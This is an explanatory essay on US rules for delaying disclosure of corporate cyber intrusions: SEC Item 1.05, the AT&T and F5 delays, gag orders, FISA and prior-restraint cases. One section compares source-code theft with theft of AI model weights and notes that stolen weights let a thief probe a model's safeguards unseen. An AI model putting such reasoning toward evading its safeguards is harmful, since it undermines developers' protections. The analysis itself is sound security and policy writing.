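It is harder to keep an intrusion out of quarterly and annual reports. Five banking associations, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. Their joint letter, *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), lists the other duties that would remain. Companies must describe their material risks, lawsuits and financial condition in their quarterly and annual reports, and add any other material facts readers need to avoid being misled. A company that knows a foreign service has copied its most valuable designs would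 mislead investors by warning only that such a theft "could" happen.

In the calendar above, a large company whose financial year begins in January would have to file its first-quarter report by about May 10, four days before the second delay ended. Paragraph (c) does not excuse it from filing. Its lawyers would have to find wording that was accurate but did not reveal what the Attorney General wanted kept secret, and they might not succeed.

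This backstop could weaken if companies are allowed to report every six months instead of every quarter, as the SEC proposed in May 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. The half-year report would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends. In the example, a company on this schedule would owe its next report around August 9, almost four weeks after the longest delay had expired.

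A company that wants to sell new shares during a delay faces a similar problem. It has to file a registration statement describing itself to buyers, and it is strictly liable for material omissions in that document, so it can lose a lawsuit even if it meant no harm. It may have to postpone the sale. A company preparing to list for the first time would face the same liability.

Companies leave classified information out of their filings under a separate provision, Exchange Act Rule 0-6, which does not depend on the Attorney General's 30- and 60-day periods. During a delay, companies must still report to CISA, their own regulators and the people whose data the intruder took where other laws require it.

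### Holds on notices about personal data

Several of those other laws have delay provisions of their own, which law-enforcement agencies can use more easily. They all concern personal data.

| Rule | Who would otherwise hear | Who can hold up the notice | For how long | Must the company wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most state breach-notice laws | People whose data the intruder took | A law-enforcement agency | Usually while notice would impede an investigation | Usually not, since the law permits delay |
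| HIPAA rule on health records | Patients, and the news media after large breaches | A law-enforcement official, in writing | The period the official specifies | Yes |
| FCC rule on telephone records, as it stood in 2023 | Customers and the public | The FBI or Secret Service could extend an automatic wait | Seven business days, or longer if either agency so directed | Yes |
| Item 1.05(c) | Investors | The Attorney General, in writing | Up to 120 days, then only by SEC order | No |

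State laws require the least formality from officials who want a breach notice delayed. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth told the SEC that, in its experience, agencies "seldom (if ever)" put such instructions in writing. The federal rules for health and telephone records require more formality, but the holds are also more binding. A hospital normally has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify its patients, but if an official asks in writing for a delay and says how long it should last, the hospital must wait that long.

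The FCC's rule required a telephone company to report a breach of customers' calling records to the FBI and the Secret Service within seven business days, and then, in every case, to wait seven more business days before disclosing it. The SEC concluded that this was the only federal rule that actually conflicted with its own, so it added paragraph (d) to Item 1.05 to let telephone companies observe the wait without missing the SEC's deadline. By then, the FCC had already proposed dropping the wait.

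None of the other holds stops the filing to investors. The SEC considered whether the health-records hold should, and answered that it covers only notices under the health rule. A listed hospital chain could therefore be ordered not to notify its patients and still have four business days to inform its shareholders. To delay both disclosures, an investigator would need both the official's letter and the Attorney General's finding. When an intruder steals only designs or source code, Item 1.05 is the only one of these four rules that applies.

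### The dispute over the rule

The SEC's 2022 proposal had no delay provision, but the SEC asked the public whether there should be one. It received more than 150 letters, and many of the writers requested a provision. Some did so because they feared that other attackers might read about a weakness and exploit it at the same company or at others with the same software. Others feared that the filing would alert the original intruder. The Aerospace Industries Association warned that this could happen in cases where "our defense and intelligence agencies wish to keep that information secret".

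The SEC answered the first group by cutting the technical content of the filing. This does much less to answer the second, because learning that the company has found an intrusion is enough to warn a spy as watchful as the Berkeley intruder. The SEC acknowledged that some risk of this kind would remain but decided that investors' need for timely information justified it. It added that some companies already disclosed incidents before expelling the intruder.

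The SEC pointed to evidence that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced. People who know about the intrusion, including employees and the attackers, can trade at the expense of those who don't. Someone who buys during a four-month delay may pay for a company whose best technology is no longer exclusively its own. An FBI agent deciding whether to watch for another week has no particular reason to consider that buyer's loss. Item 1.05 gives weight to the buyer's interests by making disclosure the default and requiring officials to argue for a delay.

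Many companies asked the SEC for a broader exception that would allow a delay for any genuine police investigation, or at the request of other federal agencies, state police or, in one letter, foreign police. The SEC replied that it needed a single point of contact to make the system workable, and that any agency could take its concerns to the Attorney General. An ordinary criminal investigation therefore does not qualify unless disclosure would create a substantial risk to public safety or national security.

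The five banking associations petitioned the SEC on May 22, 2025, to rescind Item 1.05, and renewed the request in their letter of April 10, 2026. They wrote that financial institutions already have at least ten separate duties to report confidentially to federal agencies, so that the government and industry can organize a defense. A public filing within four business days of the materiality decision leaves less time for that work before the attackers learn that they have been found. The associations also objected that criminals threaten to report victims to the SEC unless they pay, and that filings made before the facts are clear help plaintiffs' lawyers and insurers looking for reasons to deny a claim.

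The SIFMA letter calls the Attorney General's delay "too narrow and complex". To get a delay, a company has to prepare a detailed request in the first confused days of an incident, and officials have to evaluate it within the same four business days. Small companies may not have the staff for this. During a government shutdown, the request could go to an agency that is barely working, and the rule treats an unanswered request as a refusal. These criticisms of the procedure are fair. The claim that the procedure has failed to prevent harmful disclosures is less well supported, because the letter refers only generally to the past 18 months' experience and cites no actual incidents.

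The associations' figures could also reflect companies following SEC advice about which part of the form to use. The associations reported that companies made fewer than half as many cyber filings under Item 1.05 in 2025 as in 2024, and about 50 since May 2024 under Item 8.01, a part of the form for voluntary announcements. They took this as a sign that companies can manage without Item 1.05. But in May 2024 the head of the responsible SEC division reminded companies that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents. Some companies had been using it for incidents they did not expect to matter, and they would be expected to move those filings to Item 8.01 if they took the advice.

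Without Item 1.05, companies would go back to disclosing incidents under Item 8.01 and in their regular reports, neither of which sets a deadline that runs from the incident. The Attorney General's power to delay disclosure would end too, because there would be no such deadline to suspend. After a state-sponsored intrusion, an agent could ask a listed company to stay silent for a month, and between regular reports the company could often agree without any official having to explain the danger in writing. The company could also choose silence on its own, and the time limit on the Attorney General's delay would no longer apply.

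The SEC has become more sympathetic to such arguments since 2023. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, argued in 2024 that the agency should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, complained of an "avalanche of immaterial information" and opened a review of Regulation S-K, the agency's main set of disclosure requirements. Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* reported that comments were due by April 13. The SEC has since proposed making quarterly reports optional and, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*, cutting what companies reveal about executives' pay. As of mid-November 2026 it had apparently not proposed changing or rescinding Item 1.05, so the four-day deadline still applied and companies still needed the Attorney General's finding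 to postpone it.

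## AT&T in 2024 and F5 in 2025, two delays that the companies disclosed

The Attorney General's power to delay a filing dates from the SEC rule that took effect in December 2023, and outsiders can follow its use in only two cases. In 2024 criminals stole call records from AT&T, the telephone company. In 2025 F5, a Seattle company whose products manage and protect network traffic, disclosed that a foreign state's hackers had stolen its source code. Each company mentioned the Justice Department's delay determination when it told investors about the theft, so the dates come from AT&T's filings (2024) and F5's *Form 8-K* (2025).

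| | AT&T, 2024 | F5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company learns of the intrusion | April 19 | August 9 |
| First delay determination | May 9 (day 20) | September 12 (day 34) |
| Second delay determination | June 5 (day 47) | None mentioned |
| Public disclosure | July 12 (day 84) | October 15 (day 67) |
| Days from first determination to disclosure | 64 | 33 |

The state-sponsored intrusion at F5 stayed secret for less time than the AT&T breach, and the Justice Department's determination accounts for only about half of that time. F5 kept quiet for the first 34 days without a determination. It did not need one until it judged the incident material, and its filing does not say when it did. But the Justice Department has to act before the filing is due, so a determination on September 12 implies that F5 judged the incident material on September 8 or later, at least 30 days after it learned of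 the intrusion. By the same reasoning, AT&T took at least 14 days to make that judgment.

A month may have been reasonable for F5, which had to work out what an intruder with long-standing access had copied. But the SEC expects a company to decide quickly once it knows that an intruder has reached its most important assets, which for a software company include source code. The filing doesn't show when F5 discovered that its source code had been taken, or whether an agent asked it to keep quiet before it disclosed the intrusion. F5 may have stayed silent in August because it was asked to, because it chose to, or because it was still investigating.

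### AT&T's call records

Friedman (2024) reported in *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident* that AT&T learned of the theft because someone claimed to have copied its call logs. The thieves had taken six months of records from AT&T's account with Snowflake, a cloud-storage vendor, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2024). The records covered nearly all of AT&T's customers. They showed which numbers had been in contact, how often, and for how long in total, and some also identified the cell tower, which gives a rough location. They did not include names or the content of calls, but AT&T acknowledged that free online tools can often match a number to a name.

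The delay may have had two reasons. The first is that an announcement could have spoiled an arrest, which is one of the dangers in the Justice Department's guidelines. AT&T said it was working with law enforcement to arrest those involved. The second is that the stolen records could have exposed informants. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to AT&T that the theft had put the data of over 90 million people at risk, possibly including records from federal agencies. An investigator's call log shows whom the investigator talks to, and some of those people may be informants. Publicity could have prompted the thieves, or anyone who bought the file from them, to look for those numbers. Friedman gave no details but described the grounds as national security concerns, which fits the second reason better than the first.

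The delay can't have been meant mainly to keep the thief from learning that AT&T knew about the theft, since someone who claims to have stolen a file expects the owner to hear about it. The burden fell on customers who needed to keep their calls private, such as a journalist's source or a person avoiding a violent former partner. They went twelve weeks without knowing that a stranger might have a record of those calls.

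Customers later sued. A settlement covers this theft and an earlier leak that AT&T announced in March 2024, and the claims period has closed, according to the Telecom Data Settlement website.

### What the intruder took from F5

F5's main product line, BIG-IP, sits between the internet and an organization's applications, where it inspects incoming traffic and passes it on. F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, told investors that devices of this type "control 100% of the traffic going into mission-critical applications". Someone who breaks into one is therefore well placed to read passwords and reach the machines behind it. F5's customers include government agencies and much of the Fortune 500.

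The intruder had long-term access to the systems on which F5 developed BIG-IP and to a store of engineering knowledge, and copied files from both. These contained portions of the source code, which would make it much easier to look for weaknesses than studying a finished device, and notes on flaws that F5 had found but not yet announced, which would spare the intruder some of the search. They also contained configuration details for a small percentage of customers, which could show how those customers had set up their equipment.

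An intruder in a development system can do more harm by adding a hidden weakness to the code than by copying it, because the company will deliver the weakness to every customer in the next update. F5 found no evidence that this had happened. It hired the security firms NCC Group and IOActive to examine the code, and neither had found a critical flaw, according to CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor*. *F5 Security Incident* (Mushahwar, McGee and Kaletka, 2025), a law firm's alert to clients, also reported that outside reviews had found no sign of tampering.

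F5 said only that the intruder was a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor". A day after F5's filing, which had been delayed by two months, Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) reported that people familiar with the matter blamed Chinese state-backed hackers. An analyst at Raymond James, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the intruder had been inside F5's systems for at least 12 months.

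### Patches, a directive and a British warning on one day

On October 15 F5 released updates for BIG-IP and four related products, and advice on protecting devices and checking for suspicious logins. CISA issued an emergency directive that, according to the cloud-security company Wiz, told federal agencies to update and harden their F5 systems immediately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that an attacker who compromised a device could steal credentials, move to other machines and keep their access, according to Sophos' *F5 network compromised*. A senior US official spoke of potentially "catastrophic" compromises, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025).

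Agencies can hardly have prepared all this in an afternoon, so at least some officials must have known in advance what F5 would announce and when. A good deal of private communication therefore took place during the public silence.

F5 gave no reason for the delay, stating in its filing only that the Justice Department had found it warranted. CyberScoop attributed the delay to "ongoing law enforcement considerations", but the filing doesn't give that reason. The best clue comes from an October 27 earnings call quoted in Smith's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), which an F5 shareholder filed. Locoh-Donou said F5 had first worked to contain the intruder and had then prepared fixes for all the undisclosed high-severity flaws as quickly as possible, "enabling thousands of customers to promptly deploy critical updates upon disclosure".

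That matches the first danger in the guidelines, a weakness that has no patch. The department's reason is still an inference, because Locoh-Donou was describing F5's own work and not the department's finding. The department may also have been worried about government agencies that used BIG-IP, or about an informant. F5 wrote that it "learned" of the intrusion without saying how, and if an agency had told it, an early announcement might have endangered the agency's source.

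A long surveillance operation like the one at Berkeley seems unlikely. F5 said that it began containing the intruder promptly and saw no new activity afterwards. A careful spy would notice losing access to a network he had used for a year. The delay probably did more to protect the repairs than to preserve any chance of watching him.

F5's regular schedule may also have influenced the date. The company released the fixes with its October quarterly security notice, which customers would have been expecting anyway.

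### Whether the delay left customers exposed

For 67 days, F5's customers relied on its devices without knowing that a foreign intelligence service might have information about unpatched flaws in them. The law firm DiCello Levitt (2026), which represents investors suing F5, says over 260,000 systems were open to possible attack. This figure doesn't show that the intruder attacked any of them.

F5 said it knew of no exploitation of the undisclosed flaws, and of none that were critical or would let an attacker run code on a device remotely. CyberScoop noted that the British agency also saw no indication that the theft had affected customers' networks. These statements are only partly reassuring, because customers had no particular reason to examine their F5 devices until October 15, and many companies delete their logs after 90 days. By the time those companies looked, their logs from much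 of the intrusion would have been gone.

The case for waiting is that an announcement without patches helps attackers more than customers. The original intruder already had the notes, but other hackers would learn that BIG-IP had serious flaws and start looking for them. The intruder, knowing that fixes were coming, would also have a reason to use the flaws while they still worked. If the company instead releases the patches quietly before the announcement, attackers can compare the new software with the old to find out what changed, while customers who see no urgency put off installing it. Releasing the fixes and the explanation together lets customers protect themselves and gives them a reason to do it quickly. Locoh-Donou said one North American technology company updated 814 devices in six hours during the first weekend.

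Even without a patch, customers could have taken some precautions, such as restricting who could reach the devices' control panels or watching the devices more closely. Whether early notice would have done more good than harm depends on how many other attackers it would have attracted. Suppose, hypothetically, that the spy breaks into five customers a week when nobody suspects anything and three a week when customers are on guard.

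| Policy over nine weeks without patches | Break-ins by the spy | Break-ins by other attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Early notice, attracting few others (one a week) | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Early notice, attracting many others (ten a week) | 27 | 90 | 117 |

Silence is better here if an announcement would lead to more than two extra break-ins a week. F5's statement that it knew of no critical flaws weakens the case for both silence and an announcement, because it means that other hackers would have found less if they had gone looking and that the intruder's notes were less dangerous than they might have been.

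A company can reduce the dilemma by privately warning the customers with the most to lose, although each warning makes a leak more likely. The need to release fixes and disclosure together justifies silence only until the fixes are ready. Outsiders don't know when F5's fixes were ready, so they can't tell whether the whole delay was necessary.

### What the silence cost investors

F5's shares fell 13.9% over two trading days, from $343.17 at the close on October 14, the day before the disclosure, to $295.35 at the close on October 16. Glancy Law, a firm that represents shareholders, put the second day's drop at 10.7%.

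The intrusion itself caused most of this loss. If F5 had announced it in August, the shares would presumably have fallen then, perhaps further, because the company would have had no patches to offer. The delay changed who bore the loss. A person who bought 100 shares at the closing price on October 14 was down $4,782 two days later, and whoever sold them had escaped that loss by luck. Everyone who bought shares during the delay took a similar risk without knowing it.

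On October 27 F5 forecast revenue growth of 0% to 4% for the coming year. Locoh-Donou said the company would have expected mid-single-digit growth if not for the intrusion, which might lead customers to postpone purchases while they checked their systems. The shares fell again, by 10.9% according to the complaint.

The pessimism about F5 did not last. F5 (2026) reported that revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2026 was 11% higher than a year earlier. At about the time of that report, in late July, the shares were trading at roughly $470, judging by an analyst's target price on Google's page for the stock. On October 28, 2026, they fell about 20% in a day, more than they had after the disclosure. *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* (Bishop, 2026) attributes the fall to ordinary commercial reasons, a forecast of slower growth and thinner margins. The direct expense of the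 intrusion was also small for a company of F5's size. F5's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists $3 million in cyber incident costs for the financial year that ended two weeks before the announcement.

Matthew Smith filed the lawsuit, *Smith v. F5*, in federal court in Seattle on December 19, 2025. He is suing F5 and four executives on behalf of everyone who bought the company's securities between October 28, 2024, and October 27, 2025. He alleges that the executives praised F5's security while an intruder was inside its network, and that the October 15 announcement was misleading because it left out the likely cost to the business. Hagens Berman, another shareholders' law firm, says the case is about the "timing and propriety" of F5's disclosures.

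Securities fraud requires a company to have misled investors knowingly or recklessly. That will be hard to show for much of the complaint, because seven of the eight earnings calls and presentations it lists took place before August 9, when F5 says it learned of the intrusion. The eighth is harder to dismiss because it took place on September 9, a month after the discovery and three days before the determination. Locoh-Donou, answering a Goldman Sachs analyst's questions in front of investors, called F5 "absolutely critical to all application security". F5 can argue that this was general salesmanship about its products, which no reasonable investor would take as a report on its own network.

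The Justice Department's determination lets a company delay its filing, but it doesn't permit misleading statements. If executives at a company in F5's position keep their public engagements during the delay, they will face questions they can't answer fully. If they cancel, investors may guess that something is wrong.

On March 13, 2026, Judge Kymberly Evanson named DiCello Levitt lead counsel for the investors. She did not rule on their claims, and the court appears not to have ruled since on whether the case can go to trial.

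### How many other delays there have been

AT&T and F5 seem to be the only companies that have publicly described such a delay, and no new example appears to have emerged in 2026. Officials have granted more delays than these two. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference in June 2024, Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division and handled these decisions for the Attorney General, said that the department had delayed companies' disclosures "on a number of occasions". He gave no figures, according to a June 11 blog post in *Cybersecurity* (Ervine, 2024).

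AT&T's delay was in force when Olsen spoke, but the public did not learn of it for another month. The "occasions" he mentioned may include more than one decision about the same company, since AT&T alone received two determinations. But the newspaper's phrase "several times" is hard to reconcile with a single company, because the rule was then less than six months old. There appears to be no official count of requests or refusals, so nobody outside the government can say whether the Justice Department grants most requests.

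A delay leaves no public trace while it lasts, so investors can't tell a company with a delay from one that has had no intrusion. The company files nothing about it, and the Attorney General's notice goes to the SEC, which can't publish the notice without revealing the intrusion. The SEC's public database has no placeholder for a late filing.

Some delays may never become public. Item 1.05 requires a company to describe the incident, and AT&T and F5 had a motive to add that the Justice Department had authorized the delay, because otherwise they would have seemed to be breaking the rule. Another company might give the date of the intrusion without explaining the delay, and readers would probably assume that the investigation had taken a long time. A company might also conclude during the delay that the incident was not material, and never file.

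Members of Congress had to work from the same limited information. In a letter to the Justice Department about the AT&T theft, Grassley took the dates of the determinations from AT&T's filing. The department could publish a yearly total of requests and delays without naming any company, which would reveal little more than Olsen already has.

### Source code and model weights

Of the known cases, the theft of F5's source code most resembles a theft of model weights. A thief can copy either without customers noticing, and neither contains the personal data that triggers breach notices. A thief with source code can search it for flaws without touching a customer's device, and one with weights can try thousands of ways around a model's safeguards without the developer seeing the attempts.

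F5 could limit the damage from the theft in a way that an AI developer could not if a foreign government stole its model. F5 could repair the flaws described in the stolen notes, which became less useful as customers installed the updates. The intruder still has the source code and may find flaws that F5 has missed, but F5 can patch those too when it learns of them. An AI developer can strengthen the safeguards on the model it runs for its own customers, but it can't update the copy on a foreign government's computers.

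This also affects how long a delay can be justified. F5 and the officials it worked with had a natural end date, the day the patches were ready, when they could tell customers exactly what to install. After a theft of weights, the developer would have no patch to wait for. Officials who wanted a delay would need another reason, such as protecting a source or preparing an operation, and neither has a set end date.

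## Whether US law can force a hacked company to stay silent

AT&T and F5 had permission to delay disclosure, but the SEC's rule would have let either company file early. Officials would need another law to stop a company from announcing a state-sponsored intrusion. Several federal laws require companies to keep secrets, but they protect the government's own demands for information or narrow classes of technical data. None of the six laws in the table makes it an offense simply to say that a foreign government broke into the company's network.

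| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they may not reveal | How long it lasts | Does it cover a victim's own knowledge of an intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter, 18 U.S.C. 2709 | Telephone and internet companies that receive one | That the FBI sought or obtained records | No fixed end, with periodic FBI reviews | No |
| Order under 18 U.S.C. 2705(b) | Online service providers that receive a demand for a user's data | That the warrant, subpoena or court order exists | As long as the court sets, usually a year at most | No |
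| FISA order | Companies that must help with surveillance | The surveillance and their part in it | No fixed end | Not usually, but arguably if the surveillance is on the victim's own network |
| Grand jury secrecy, Rule 6(e) | Jurors, prosecutors and court staff, but not witnesses | What happens before the grand jury | No fixed end | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants and others who know of the order | The invention | One year, renewable | No |
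| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone who holds restricted data | Data on nuclear weapons and materials | Until the government declassifies the data | No, though it covers a stolen weapon design |

Employees with security clearances have also signed secrecy agreements, which cover the classified information they receive.

### Demands for records that come with a gag

A national security letter is a written demand for a customer's records that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) lists five statutes that authorize such letters, some of them for the records of banks and credit agencies. Section 2709 covers telephone and internet companies. It lets the FBI find out who holds an account and which other accounts that person has been in contact with, but the FBI can't use it to demand the contents of messages.

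The secrecy applies only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations, according to the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2709*. The company may then tell only its lawyer and the employees it needs to collect the records. Someone who knowingly breaks this rule to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

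These gags originally had no end date. In 2015 Congress required the Justice Department to review them periodically, and under the department's procedures the FBI does so when an investigation closes and three years after it opens. The study of national security letters found that gags on letters companies later published had been getting shorter since 2010. This probably overstates the change, because a recent letter can appear in the sample only if its gag ended quickly.

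Companies are not allowed to publish an exact count of the national security letters they receive. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, reports that it received between 1 and 249 national security requests in the second half of 2019. It asks for court review of the gag on every letter, which gives the government 30 days to go to court and justify the secrecy.

Judges can issue orders under section 2705(b) in ordinary criminal cases as well as espionage cases. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lets a court forbid an online service to tell anyone "of the existence of the warrant, subpoena, or court order." The court must have reason to believe that telling people would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation or delay a trial. *DC Circuit Limits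 Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that without such an order, a company may normally tell its user about the demand.

These orders expire. In late 2022 the Justice Department obtained one to accompany several grand jury subpoenas, including one to the social-media company Pinterest. A judge extended the order at least once. When it ran out, Pinterest told the user whose account was involved, and she asked a court to unseal the subpoena, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*.

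The best-known dispute over section 2705(b) began in January 2023, when prosecutors served Twitter with a search warrant for Donald Trump's account and a 180-day order not to disclose it. Twitter argued that the gag order violated its right to free speech and refused to hand over the data until a judge had ruled on that argument. The judge ordered it to comply or be fined $50,000 for the first day of delay, with the fine doubling each day after that. Twitter finished three days late and owed $350,000. The fine was for the delay, as Twitter had kept the warrant secret. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld both the gag order and the fine in *In re Sealed Case* (Pan, 2023). The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in October 2024 (JURIST, *US Supreme Court denies X appeal challenging constitutionality of nondisclosure order*, 2024).

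The same appeals court set a limit two years later. In December 2023, prosecutors had obtained a gag order that they could attach to any subpoena in one investigation over the following year if they judged that disclosure would be harmful. *In re Sealed Case* (Garcia, 2025) held that the law requires the court to make that judgment. A judge can hardly know in advance whether each future subpoena will need a gag order. The ruling left open the possibility of a narrower advance order.

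Outsiders may find it hard to check whether judges now follow this ruling. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided that records behind such orders can stay sealed, so the public may never learn what evidence persuaded a judge, as Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* points out.

### When the surveillance is inside the victim's network

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) comes closest to restricting what a victim can say about an intrusion. A special court that sits in secret issues most FISA orders. A company that receives one must help with the surveillance in a way that will "protect its secrecy", according to *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2024), the government's argument to the Supreme Court in another case that Twitter brought.

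A surveillance order usually requires a company to keep secret that the government is watching one of its customers. But the target could be a foreign spy who has broken into the company itself, and the order could require the company's engineers to help agents record what he does. If the company announced that it had found an intruder, he would leave and the surveillance would fail. The government could argue that the announcement breached the company's duty to keep the surveillance secret, even if the company never mentioned the order. The company could answer that the statute protects the surveillance, not the intrusion, which the company knew about before the order arrived. No public ruling appears to settle the point.

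The government rarely needs such an order if the victim cooperates. Federal wiretap law lets investigators monitor a trespasser on a computer network if the network's owner agrees, and FISA has an exception for such monitoring. A company that agrees is acting voluntarily, as the Berkeley laboratory did. Giving permission doesn't put it under a FISA secrecy duty, and it can withdraw that permission later.

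### Grand juries, patents and bomb designs

Prosecutors investigating an intrusion often use a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the jurors, prosecutors and court staff to keep the proceedings secret. It does not bind witnesses, and it forbids courts to impose secrecy on anyone it does not list. The committee that drafted the rule thought that silencing witnesses would be an "unnecessary hardship". A hacked company that gives a grand jury its network logs can therefore disclose both the intrusion and the subpoena the same day.

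A prosecutor can, however, seek a section 2705(b) court order barring an online service from disclosing a grand jury subpoena for a user's data. Some states also impose secrecy on witnesses before their own grand juries, and Florida was one of 15 that did so in 1990.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defense agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency thinks secrecy is necessary. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to the patent and face a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. The act applies even to inventors who paid for all of the work themselves, but it protects only the technical content of the invention. If a spy steals the design, the act does not stop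 the inventor from announcing the theft, although the announcement may have to leave out the design.

The Invention Secrecy Act is unlikely to cover an AI developer's weights. A patent application describes how an invention works, and a developer would have no reason to include billions of trained numbers in one.

The Atomic Energy Act covers more people. *Security Classification of Information* traces its controls to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Congress kept the project's strict secrecy in the original 1946 act, which introduced the term "Restricted Data", and revised the act in 1954. Restricted Data includes information on designing nuclear weapons and producing the materials for them. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that under the government's reading of the act, such information is secret from the moment someone thinks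 of it, even if the government never stamped it secret and the author didn't get it from an official source.

Even this law would let a hacked weapons laboratory announce the intrusion, as long as the announcement did not reveal the data. No comparable statute makes AI weights secret from the moment they are created. If Congress passed a similar one, a developer could be prosecuted for publishing its model but would still be free to report its theft.

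### The cloud company and its customer

Many companies keep their data on rented servers, so after an intrusion a court order can silence the supplier while the victim remains free to speak. Suppose a foreign spy takes over a server that a turbine maker rents from a cloud company and uses it to store stolen designs. The FBI traces the designs to the server. On March 1, 2027, agents serve the cloud company with a search warrant for the server's contents and a 180-day nondisclosure order under section 2705(b).

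The FBI doesn't have to tell the turbine maker about the warrant. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) allows investigators with a warrant to take a customer's stored data "without required notice to the subscriber or customer". The cloud company copies the server, but its account manager can't mention the warrant to the turbine maker until the order expires on August 28, even if they speak every week.

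On March 10 the turbine maker's own staff notice strange logins and discover the spy. The order was addressed to somebody else, so it does not bind the turbine maker, which has never received the warrant and doesn't know it exists. The turbine maker can publish a press release that day. Even if the release ruins the investigation, the FBI has no claim against the company under the order.

The cloud company's position is less clear if it had noticed the strange logins itself in February. The order forbids it to reveal the warrant, but not to send the customer its usual security alert. A gag order can still lead a company to withhold information the order doesn't formally cover. A cautious lawyer might advise silence because the customer could guess the reason for an unusual alert, and a judge might treat a broad hint as disclosure.

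Investigators could avoid some of this by going to the victim first. Justice Department guidance from December 2017 tells prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself when that is practical and would not compromise the investigation. The business would then learn of the problem at once, but in most cases prosecutors could only ask it to stay quiet.

AI developers can be either the provider or the customer in this example. They store their users' conversations, so they can receive demands for information about those users that come with gag orders. Many also rent computers from larger companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the FBI suspected that a spy was copying a developer's model weights from one of those companies' data centers, it could serve that company with a warrant and a gag order, and the developer might not find out until later.

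### Two attempts to stop a publication

An agency with no suitable statute could still ask a judge for an injunction ordering the company not to publish. An order that stops speech in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts distrust it more than punishment afterward. The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, holding that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it.

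The short opinion did not explain what would overcome the presumption, and the justices disagreed about it. Justices Black and Douglas thought nothing could. Justice Stewart, in a passage the government's brief quotes, wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

Douglas also argued more narrowly that no statute authorized the injunction, a point that would help a hacked company. In 1917, senators had debated a bill that would have given the president a general power, in a national emergency caused by war or the threat of it, to prohibit the publication of defense information useful to an enemy. The Senate rejected that provision after members objected that it would violate the First Amendment.

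Eight years later a judge did stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, issued a temporary restraining order and then, in late March, a preliminary injunction. He concluded that the article contained restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act and that publishing it would also meet Stewart's test. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*).

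According to a later ruling in the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), Warren would have granted the injunction even without a statute, because of the likely harm to the nation. This matters more for hacked companies than his reading of the act. If other judges agreed, an agency could ask a court to silence a company without pointing to any law that made the information secret.

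The injunction failed in practice. The magazine argued that the article's three main ideas were already public, and other publications took up the subject. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress* reported that in September 1979 the government abandoned its effort to suppress the article, although the Justice Department was still considering prosecutions. No appeals court decided whether Warren had been right.

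### What a company knows on its own

Later cases have distinguished between what people already know and what they learn by taking part in a government proceeding. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), a Florida reporter had testified to a grand jury about possible misconduct he had uncovered by local officials. State law forbade him ever to reveal his testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban as it applied to a witness's own testimony after the grand jury had finished. The reporter had been free to publish what he knew before he testified, and the state could not permanently take away that freedom by summoning him to repeat it in private.

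The ruling did not decide what a state may forbid while a grand jury is still sitting. In a separate opinion, Justice Scalia doubted that even then the state could stop a witness from disclosing what he knew before he testified. He thought the state might have better reasons to keep the proceedings themselves secret, including what the witness told the jurors he knew.

What a hacked company finds in its own logs is like the reporter's notes, while the existence of a warrant is like the grand jury's proceedings, because the company knows of it only through the government. Pan relied on this distinction in the Twitter case, noting that the gag covered only what the company had learned through its part in the investigation. Twitter could still discuss the investigation in general.

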